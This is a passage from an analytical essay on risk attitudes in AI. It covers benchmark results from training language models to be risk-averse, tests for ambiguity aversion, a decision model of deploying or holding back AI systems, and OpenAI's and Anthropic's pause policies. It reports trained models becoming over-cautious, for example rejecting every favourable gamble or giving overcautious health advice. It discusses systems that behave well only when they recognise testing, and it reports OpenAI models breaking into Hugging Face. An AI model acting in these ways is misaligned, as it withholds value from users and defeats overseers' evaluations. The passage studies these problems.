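| Qwen3.8-27B | 28% | 46% | 50% | 49% | 95% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 47% | 85% | 83% | 46% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 63% | 83% | 51% | 75% |

The ranking is almost reversed. On the Qwen models, character training scores 90% and 95%, against 46% to 57% for the other methods. Fine-tuning and tie training both beat character training on the smaller Gemma model, and tie training also beats it on the larger one. Each format has only 64 to 70 questions, and each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

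When dividing a budget, the character-trained Qwen models typically wrote between 2,400 and 4,000 tokens, while Gemma-4-31B wrote two tokens. The Qwen models may therefore have learned to carry out the calculation, and Gemma-4-31B to pick whatever looks safest. These strategies are hard to distinguish with the multiple-choice benchmark because its questions at medium to astronomical stakes offer only Cooperate and Rebel options, so a model that always avoids the riskier option does well on them.

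A model's answers about itself can also differ from its choices. After training with its best constitution, Qwen3.8-27B gave the risk-averse answer to 97% of questions about its attitudes, but chose Cooperate in only 39% of the gambles on the main benchmark.

### Too much caution

A fifth format tests for excessive caution with gambles that a CARA agent with α = 0.01 should only just accept. For example, that agent values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, so it should choose the gamble over a sure $37. An agent with α = 0.1 values the gamble at about $7, so it would take the $37.

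All four untrained models accepted every favourable gamble in this test. After character training, the Qwen models still accepted at least 97%, but Gemma-4-12B accepted 59% and Gemma-4-31B accepted none. Gemma-4-31B, which had the best score at astronomical stakes, was therefore the most over-cautious model. When dividing a budget, it typically put nothing into the gamble, although the right share was always between 8% and 69%.

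The original benchmark also tests for over-caution, but the results are harder to interpret. In one question, the target agent should prefer an 82% chance of $749, which it values at about $171, to an option with an expected value of about $1,670, which it values at about $164. Over-cautious and risk-neutral agents both choose the second option, so a wrong answer does not show which mistake the model made.

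Caution can also spread to choices where the designer didn't want it. Under the constitutions, the model should be cautious with its own resources but follow a user's preferences when handling the user's money. With its best constitution, Gemma-4-31B made the CARA choice 81% of the time with its own computing hours and 26% of the time with a user's money. With tie training, the rates were 54% for its own computing hours and 81% for a user's money. The benchmark treats the higher rate with a user's money as better generalisation, but a user who wants the highest expected return would be worse off.

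Dhoot and colleagues also found an unintended increase in preference for immediate reward, measured by how often models chose a smaller reward now over a larger one later. Averaged over the twelve constitutions, the rate rose on every model:

| Model | Before training | After training | After training on an unrelated character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 68% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 72% | 53% |
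| Gemma-4-12B | 25% | 43% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% | 26% | 6% |

The unrelated character, who looks after a small-town mineral museum, accounts for some of the rise on the Qwen models but almost none on the Gemma models, where the content about risk seems to be responsible. The rise could make cooperation more expensive if developers pay for work only after they can judge it. Delaying the $393 payment by five years raises it to about $633 at the earlier discount rate of 10% a year, but to almost $3,000 at 50%.

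Excessive caution has more immediate costs in advice and business. Instead of a gamble with an expected value of $10 million, Claude Opus 5 would accept about $8.5 million for certain, and Sonnet 5 about $7.6 million. For a risk-neutral user, one such choice could lose an average of $1.5 million with Opus 5 or $2.4 million with Sonnet 5. Ouyang and colleagues found that the caution produced by alignment training persists despite prompts meant to change it and affects models' economic forecasts.

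In *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that overcautious health advice from chatbots can harm people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder by encouraging them to check for symptoms, seek unnecessary tests or avoid clinics. Their evidence is preliminary. They put 21 questions to three chatbots, and one of the researchers labelled the answers. A second person labelled ten of them and agreed only moderately with the first. The study did not follow any patients or count answers that were not cautious enough.

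### From hypothetical gambles to conduct

The models in these experiments gained and lost nothing, so a model that calculates the expected value of imaginary tokens may be treating the question as arithmetic. If so, its answer would be weak evidence of what it would do with money or computing power of its own. The models' answers shifted when prompts attached consequences to the tokens, which suggests that experiments with imaginary stakes underestimate caution. But those consequences also existed only in the prompt, and Mikaelson and colleagues take no position on whether the models believed them.

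Simple gambles also leave out much of what makes real decisions difficult. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues asked models to choose as people with particular backgrounds would. The models did reasonably well in simplified settings but worse in more complex ones. The token and money tests used only even odds, so they did not test how models treat a one-in-a-million disaster, where CVaR and the entropic measure disagree most.

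In a more informative experiment, researchers would give an AI agent a small amount of real money that they could afford to lose, and let the agent spend it during ordinary work. They could then compare its spending with its answers to hypothetical gambles. A close match would make the hypothetical answers more credible as evidence of behavior at similar stakes, but it could not show what the agent would do if it had a real chance of seizing power.

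### Testing for ambiguity aversion and plan reversals

None of the experiments described above offers a model Ellsberg's bets or checks whether it keeps to a plan. *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, comes closest to offering Ellsberg's bets. It compares the choices 20 models made when the prompt stated the odds with those they made when they had to learn the odds from experience, and it reports a difference between reasoning and conversational models. A model that prefers stated odds could be averse to ambiguity, but it could also have misjudged the odds it had to infer.

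A direct test could measure a model's certainty equivalent for a $100 bet on each colour in Ellsberg's urn and in an urn with 30 balls of each colour. A model that is only risk-averse would value every bet below $33.33, but would value black equally in both urns. An ambiguity-averse model would value both black and yellow less in Ellsberg's urn. The test needs both colours because a model that only estimates that there are few black balls would value yellow more. Researchers should also run the test reworded as a different problem, such as one about faults in three machine parts, because the original is probably in the models' training data.

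The two-branch coin example, in which tails pays 20 and heads offers a choice between a sure 4 and the gamble, can reveal whether a model reverses its plan. The researcher asks the model for a plan before the toss. In a separate conversation, the researcher tells the model that the coin has landed on heads and asks it to choose. Repeating the second question with a payoff of 2 on tails instead of 20 checks whether the model considers only what can still happen.

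| Decision rule | Plan before the toss (tails pays 20) | Choice after heads (tails paid 20) | Choice after heads (tails paid 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | gamble | gamble | gamble |
| Entropic, α = 0.1 | sure 4 | sure 4 | sure 4 |
| CVaR at q = 0.5, choosing afresh | gamble | sure 4 | sure 4 |
| CVaR at q = 0.5, with precommitment | gamble | gamble | sure 4 |

The researcher has to ask in separate conversations because a model that can see its earlier plan may repeat it just for consistency. The researcher also has to ask many times, since a model that chooses at random will sometimes appear to reverse its plan. A model that really reverses would choose the gamble more often when asked before the toss than when asked after heads.

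Results so far suggest that the newest OpenAI models may well pass, since a model that always maximises expected value never reverses its plan. Models that follow a fixed safety threshold are more likely to fail. Mikaelson and colleagues found that some models treat a limit as absolute when crossing it has a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. Suppose a model accepts at most a 30% chance of ending up with nothing, and otherwise takes the option with the higher average payoff. Before the toss, the plan to gamble carries a 25% chance of nothing, so the model adopts it. After heads, the chance is 50%, so the model abandons the plan and takes the sure 4.

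## Deploying or holding back a system when priors change

A developer can also abandon its plan halfway, and sometimes it is right to. Suppose a developer has built an AI system and must decide whether to deploy it or hold it back. Holding it back is worth 0. Deploying it is worth 8 in expectation if the system is safe and −10 if it is dangerous. The developer's best guess for π, the probability that the system is dangerous, is 0.2, but the developer cannot rule out any value between 0.1 and 0.5.

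Deploying is worth 8 − 18π, which is positive when π is below 4/9. An expected-utility maximiser that uses the best guess, π = 0.2, values deployment at 4.4 and deploys. A maxmin developer uses the worst case, π = 0.5, values deployment at −1, and holds the system back.

A developer with milder ambiguity aversion may still deploy. Suppose it uses the smooth rule and gives π = 0.1 a weight of 0.75 and π = 0.5 a weight of 0.25, so the mean of π is 0.2. With φ(y) = −exp(−ay), it values deployment at about 0.38 when a = 1, and so deploys. It holds the system back only if a is above about 1.39.

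### Testing before release

The developer has a test that safe systems pass 90% of the time and dangerous ones 30% of the time. The table shows each plan's value before the test.

| Plan | π = 0.1 | π = 0.2 | π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold whatever the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy whatever the result | 6.2 | 4.4 | −1 |
| Deploy only after a pass | 6.18 | 5.16 | 2.1 |
| Deploy only after a fail | 0.02 | −0.76 | −3.1 |

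Both developers now plan to deploy only if the system passes the test. The test is worth 0.76 to the expected-utility maximiser, which would have deployed without it, and 2.1 to the maxmin developer, which would have held the system back. The maxmin developer therefore values the test more, although a maxmin agent in the urn example would give up some payoff to avoid information.

If the developer updates every prior by Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the range for π to between 0.04 and 0.25. The worst case for deploying is then 8 − 18 · 0.25 = 3.5, so the maxmin developer deploys, as planned. A fail raises the range to between 0.44 and 0.875. The worst case is then −7.75, so the developer holds the system back, also as planned.

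The set of priors is not rectangular, because the single number π determines both the chance of a pass and the chance of danger after a pass. The developer still keeps to the plan because π = 0.5 is the worst prior for every plan that involves deploying, both before and after the test. After a pass, deploying also beats holding under every prior in the set, so the developer would deploy regardless of which prior it considered worst.

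### A danger nobody had listed

Now suppose the system passes, and before the release an outside researcher describes a danger that nobody at the company had considered. Perhaps the system behaves well only when it recognises that someone is testing it. If this model is right, deploying is worth −40. The developer cannot say how likely the new model is, but gives it a weight of at most 0.1. The worst case for deploying falls to

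0.9 · 3.5 + 0.1 · (−40) = −0.85,

and the maxmin developer holds after all. It would do so for any maximum weight above about 8%. The expected-utility maximiser is harder to stop. Even if it gives the new model the full weight of 0.1, it values deployment at about 1.95, and it would hold only at a weight above about 14%.

The maxmin developer planned to deploy after a pass, saw a pass, and did not deploy. This reversal does not violate time consistency, which concerns how an agent responds to evidence it foresaw. Every prior in the original set gave the new model a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero, so the developer has replaced its priors rather than updated them. Epstein and Schneider's theorem does not cover replacing priors, and neither does the proof that expected utility is consistent. A single-prior developer that gave the new model a weight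 of 0.15 would also drop its plan.

The argument that a trader can exploit an inconsistent agent also doesn't apply to replacement. To exploit the developer, a trader would have to know about the new danger first, and the profit would then come from better information. The developer may still lose whatever it spent preparing the release.

Once the new model is in the set, the developer returns to ordinary updating. Suppose the developer builds a second test that systems of the newly feared kind pass 40% of the time and all others pass 95% of the time. After a pass, the maximum weight of the new model falls from 10% to about 4.5%, the worst case rises to about 1.56, and the developer deploys. Without such a test, the maxmin developer keeps holding the system back, because adding a model to the set can never raise the worst case. A company that keeps inviting people to think of new dangers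 but can't test for them will eventually release nothing.

The opposite fault is to use replacement as an excuse. A developer that regrets its plan can always say that its view of the world has changed. To tell a real replacement from a reversal, it helps to check whether the developer had considered the supposedly new possibility when it made the plan, and whether equally strong news in the other direction would have changed its mind as readily.

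### Reserve weight, staged release and written triggers

A developer can expect that there are dangers it has not thought of. Anthropic (2026), explaining a revision of its safety policy, observed that each new capability of its models had brought new risks, and expected this to continue. When a developer can predict that it will have to replace its prior, it can prepare to do so.

The most direct way to prepare is to reserve some probability for unlisted dangers. Suppose the developer reserves up to 2%, and assumes that an unlisted danger would make deployment worth −40 and that the test would never detect it. If the system passes the test, the reserve rises to about 3.3%, the worst-case expected value is about 2.1, and the developer deploys. With a reserve of 5%, the worst-case expected value falls just below 0, and the developer holds the system back. The developer could use past releases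 to choose the reserve. If a fifth of them revealed an unlisted danger, and a tenth of those dangers were severe, 2% would be reasonable.

The developer must also guess how bad the unknown danger would be and how often a system with that danger would pass the test, and these guesses can have odd effects. With a 5% reserve, the developer deploys after two to six independent passes in a row, but holds the system back again after seven. A safe system fails one test in ten, so a long perfect record makes it more likely that the system is one that tests cannot catch. This suspicion is sensible if some systems do recognise tests, but the exact number of passes that triggers the hold depends on an assumption nobody can check.

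Staged release does not require the developer to describe the danger. Suppose it first releases the system to a tenth of its users, so that benefits and harms are a tenth as large, and extends the release only if it finds nothing wrong. In the worst case after the pass, the new model has a weight of 0.1, the ordinary dangerous system 0.225 and the safe system 0.675. If the first stage always exposes a bad system, the plan is worth

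0.675 · 8 + 0.225 · (−1) + 0.1 · (−4) = 4.775,

compared with −0.85 for a full release. The first stage does not even have to be very revealing. The worst case stays above 0 if it exposes more than about 15% of bad systems.

This approach works less well for harms that do not depend on the number of users. If one malicious user is enough to cause the whole loss of 40, the first stage must reveal at least 42% of the ordinary dangerous systems to be worth running, and it gives no protection against the new danger. The approach also requires the developer to notice when something goes wrong. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company did not find out for a week, according to Fortune (2026).

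A written trigger states in advance what will stop a release. In the example, the developer could commit to holding the system back after a pass if the weight of a newly found danger may exceed 3.5/(3.5 + L), where L is the loss that danger would cause. The limit is about 8% for a loss of 40 and 0.9% for a loss of 400. Such a rule makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient discovery, but people still have to agree on the weight and the loss, and those under pressure to release will tend to estimate both low.

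Other triggers need no estimates. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic said in November 2026 it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. A fixed wait applies whatever the evaluations show, so nobody can argue about whether the company has crossed a threshold, but it also does not lengthen for a model that seems more dangerous. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

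### Waiting to learn is not ambiguity aversion

A developer that postpones a release may look ambiguity-averse even if it isn't. The expected-utility maximiser in the example has one prior and no aversion to ambiguity, but it will wait for the test if the delay itself reduces utility by less than 0.76. It waits because the test may change its decision and a release may be irreversible. Economists call the expected gain from keeping the decision open the option value of waiting.

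One way to separate the two motives for holding back is to ask what the developer would do if it had no test to run and so could learn nothing more. An expected-utility maximiser would deploy at once, since it would gain nothing by waiting. A maxmin developer would hold the system back forever. Someone who argues for a pause "until we know more" is therefore not committed to maxmin, but has to say what they expect to learn from it.

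Economists have studied the same question for whole societies. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to Business and Finance, the economist Daron Acemoglu signed the call, and no discernible pause followed. Later that year, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) modelled many sectors that can each adopt a new technology while society learns about its risks. In the model, the best path of adoption is gradual and convex, starting slowly and speeding up. One reason to go slowly is that adoption may be hard to reverse once the harm is known.

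*Regulating Transformative Technologies* shows that faster growth in a technology's productivity makes slower adoption optimal if the social damage is large and proportional to that productivity. This makes sense if waiting gives up only present benefits, which are still small, while the information gained helps protect against damage later, when the technology is far more powerful.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage they cause. This matters for proposals that rely on a developer's own caution. Suppose the developer in the example keeps the whole benefit of 8 but would bear only 3 of the loss of 10. Before any test, its worst-case expected payoff from deploying is 0.5 · 8 − 0.5 · 3 = 2.5, so even a maxmin developer would deploy, because its ambiguity aversion applies only to the losses it counts and not to those that fall on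 other people.

Gans (2025) shows in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that the case for delay depends on how people learn about harms. If regulators learn mainly by seeing AI in use, faster adoption is generally better because they can find problems and react sooner. The argument is stronger if adoption can be reversed. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

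The release example gives the same answer under the same assumptions. Suppose no test exists, but a dangerous system reveals itself after doing a tenth of its damage, and the developer can then withdraw it. Deploying is worth 6.2 at the best guess and 3.5 in the worst case, so both developers deploy. Both also do better by deploying than by waiting for the laboratory test, which was worth 5.16 and 2.1. Ambiguity aversion does not prevent learning by doing, provided that mistakes do little damage and are easy to see.

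Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans less than their conclusions suggest. Misinformation and disrupted schooling build up gradually and in public, so people can learn about them from use and respond. But if someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, the developer cannot recall the copy. A system can also do serious damage before anyone releases it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. For dangers like these, holding back the public release prevents only part of the harm, and limited trials and secure testing are better ways to learn than wide adoption.

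### What delay costs, and what rivals do

Delay has a downside even when it brings information. If waiting for the test reduces the value of the release by more than about 15%, the expected-utility maximiser does better to deploy without it. For a system that speeds up medical research, each month of delay may leave patients without treatment. Setting the value of holding at 0 counts these missed benefits as forgone gains, although they are losses to the patients.

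The example also assumes that nothing happens while the developer holds, but a rival may release a similar system. Suppose that if the developer holds, a rival with weaker safeguards releases its system with probability r, and that this system is worth 5 to the world if systems of this type are safe and −14 if they are dangerous. At π = 0.5, the rival's release is worth −4.5, so holding is worth −4.5r and deploying is worth −1. A maxmin developer that cares about the world as a whole and has no test would deploy if r were above 22%.

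This conclusion assumes that the developer's release replaces the rival's. If the rival will release its system whatever the developer does, both options carry the same additional expected loss of 4.5r, and holding is again better by 1. "Someone else will do it anyway" is a reason to deploy only if the developer's own release would prevent some of the harm, for example by drawing users away from a worse product or by funding safety research.

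Ambiguity about rivals pushes a maxmin developer towards deployment. If it knows only that r lies between 0 and 1, and its release would displace the rival's, it evaluates holding back at r = 1, which gives −4.5. Two developers that each reason this way about the other will both deploy, although both would prefer that neither did. Caution about the technology can therefore favour holding back while caution about competitors favours deploying, and a general instruction to "be cautious" does not specify which should prevail.

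Developers can also use a delay to change the payoffs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers build and test their AI systems, and rejects the comparison to a roll of dice with fixed odds. If a few weeks of work on safeguards cut the loss in the example from 10 to 5, the worst case for deploying before the test rises from −1 to 1.5, and the maxmin developer deploys without having learned anything about π. Such a delay isn't a sign of ambiguity aversion, because it also makes sense to an expected-utility maximiser if the work reduces the expected loss by more than the utility lost by waiting.

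### OpenAI and the burden of proof

OpenAI and Anthropic have both had to decide what to do when they could not tell how dangerous a model was. Formal rules such as maxmin help describe what each did, though neither company presents its policy as an application of one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets capability levels at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. The two most important are High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

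OpenAI has tended to act before it was sure that a model had reached a given capability level. In June 2025, when its models were approaching High in biology, it set out stronger safeguards and wider testing. It later rated models including GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra was Critical, based on evaluations that were only a few days old. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended automatic monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

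Under a "cannot rule out" standard, the developer has to show that the system is safe. Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards when the chance of danger is above 0.3, and the developer's range is 0.1 to 0.5. If the policy applies until the developer has ruled out danger, the developer uses 0.5 and adds the safeguards. If it applies only once the developer has shown danger, the developer uses 0.1 and doesn't add them. It also wouldn't add them if it used its best guess of 0.2. OpenAI's response to Astra resembles the first policy, and to that extent it resembles maxmin.

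The resemblance ends at the release. By early September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, as it had feared. It still released the model on 3 September, with protections against harmful cyber actions that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened. The threshold determined how much protection the model needed, and the decision to deploy depended on whether OpenAI thought the protection was enough. Outsiders therefore learn more from evidence about the safeguards than from the rating.

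The tests can be uncertain as well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for writing exploits, and that OpenAI then built a new internal version of the benchmark out of concern that the model might have been trained on the material (contamination). Contamination inflates a model's apparent capability, and a model that recognises tests may also look safer than it is. In the release example, the maxmin developer deploys after a pass only if it can rule out that dangerous systems pass 72% of the time or more.

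### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. This written trigger was also a precommitment, because the company bound itself before it knew what it would lose by pausing.

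Anthropic withdrew that pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now promises a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The policy does not require Anthropic to wait if a careless competitor is close behind.

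Anthropic's main stated reason is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. This amounts to claiming that Anthropic's own work displaces something worse, and the argument from competition depends on that claim. Anthropic added that the situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

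The commentator who writes as thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard the change as a broken promise, and that some now consider safety commitments by AI laboratories worthless. On this view, the withdrawal is an ordinary plan reversal, because a pledge to pause is meant to bind a company when it has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic removed the pledge as that moment approached. One of its board members described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a reference to Odysseus, who had himself tied up because he knew he would later want to be released.

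Anthropic's defence is that the facts turned out differently from what it had expected. In its explanation of version 3.0, Anthropic gives several examples:

- Capability thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.
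- Governments acted more slowly than it had hoped, and the political climate turned against regulation.
- Some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company. A RAND report describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

Defenders can add that Anthropic always called the policy a living document, so the original plan allowed for revisions. They can also say that the company announced the change before the pledge had required it to stop.

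Different parts of the change fit different accounts. The ambiguity of the thresholds is the part most likely to be new, since Anthropic says it did not expect it. This ambiguity is a reason to rewrite the thresholds or to decide who bears the burden of proof when the tests are unclear, but it does not explain why the company should continue when it knows its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic had already dealt with unclear cases by applying the stricter safeguards.

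One company's inability to meet the highest standards alone does bear on pausing, but this reason was not new. In the same explanation, Anthropic writes that it knew from the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve unilaterally, and that it had hoped governments would help by then. It could therefore have foreseen in 2023 that they might not. A time-consistent planner would have written down what it would do in that case, and would have given the same answer in 2026. Either Anthropic would have chosen to continue even in 2023, which means the pledge was stronger than its real plan, or it would have chosen to pause and has since changed its mind. In both cases, outsiders who relied on the pledge have a legitimate complaint, even if the new policy is better.

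### Pausing without a pledge

After Anthropic gave up the pledge, Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). On 30 November it announced two delays. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, improved, and had moved the start of the next model's main training run from November to January. It might postpone the run further if safety and security had not progressed enough by then. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as calling the delays to release and internal use "costly".

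The training delay was at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called this substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and to protect its model weights better, so the delay was mainly to improve safeguards rather than to wait for evidence.

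These delays count against the view that Anthropic will never again slow down for safety. They are weaker evidence about what it would do if a pause were expensive, because its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement and it chose both the date and the length of the delay. A pledge is valuable because it applies when the company would rather not pause, and a voluntary delay cannot show whether the company would pause in that situation.

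A trigger that binds every developer would remove much of the conflict between caution and competition. In the release example, if the rival must also hold, r falls to 0, so holding is worth 0 again and the maxmin developer holds. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed such a scheme. When a developer's model fails a set of dangerous-capability evaluations, that developer pauses related work, and the other developers do the same once notified. They resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds.

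OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar proposal in November 2026. He wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he did not say what the first limit should be or when it would take effect.

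Perplexity per token is also hard to compare across developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. An uncorrected comparison would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Developers could correct for this by measuring perplexity per character, but they would have to agree on the correction before they knew which of them the corrected limit would stop first.
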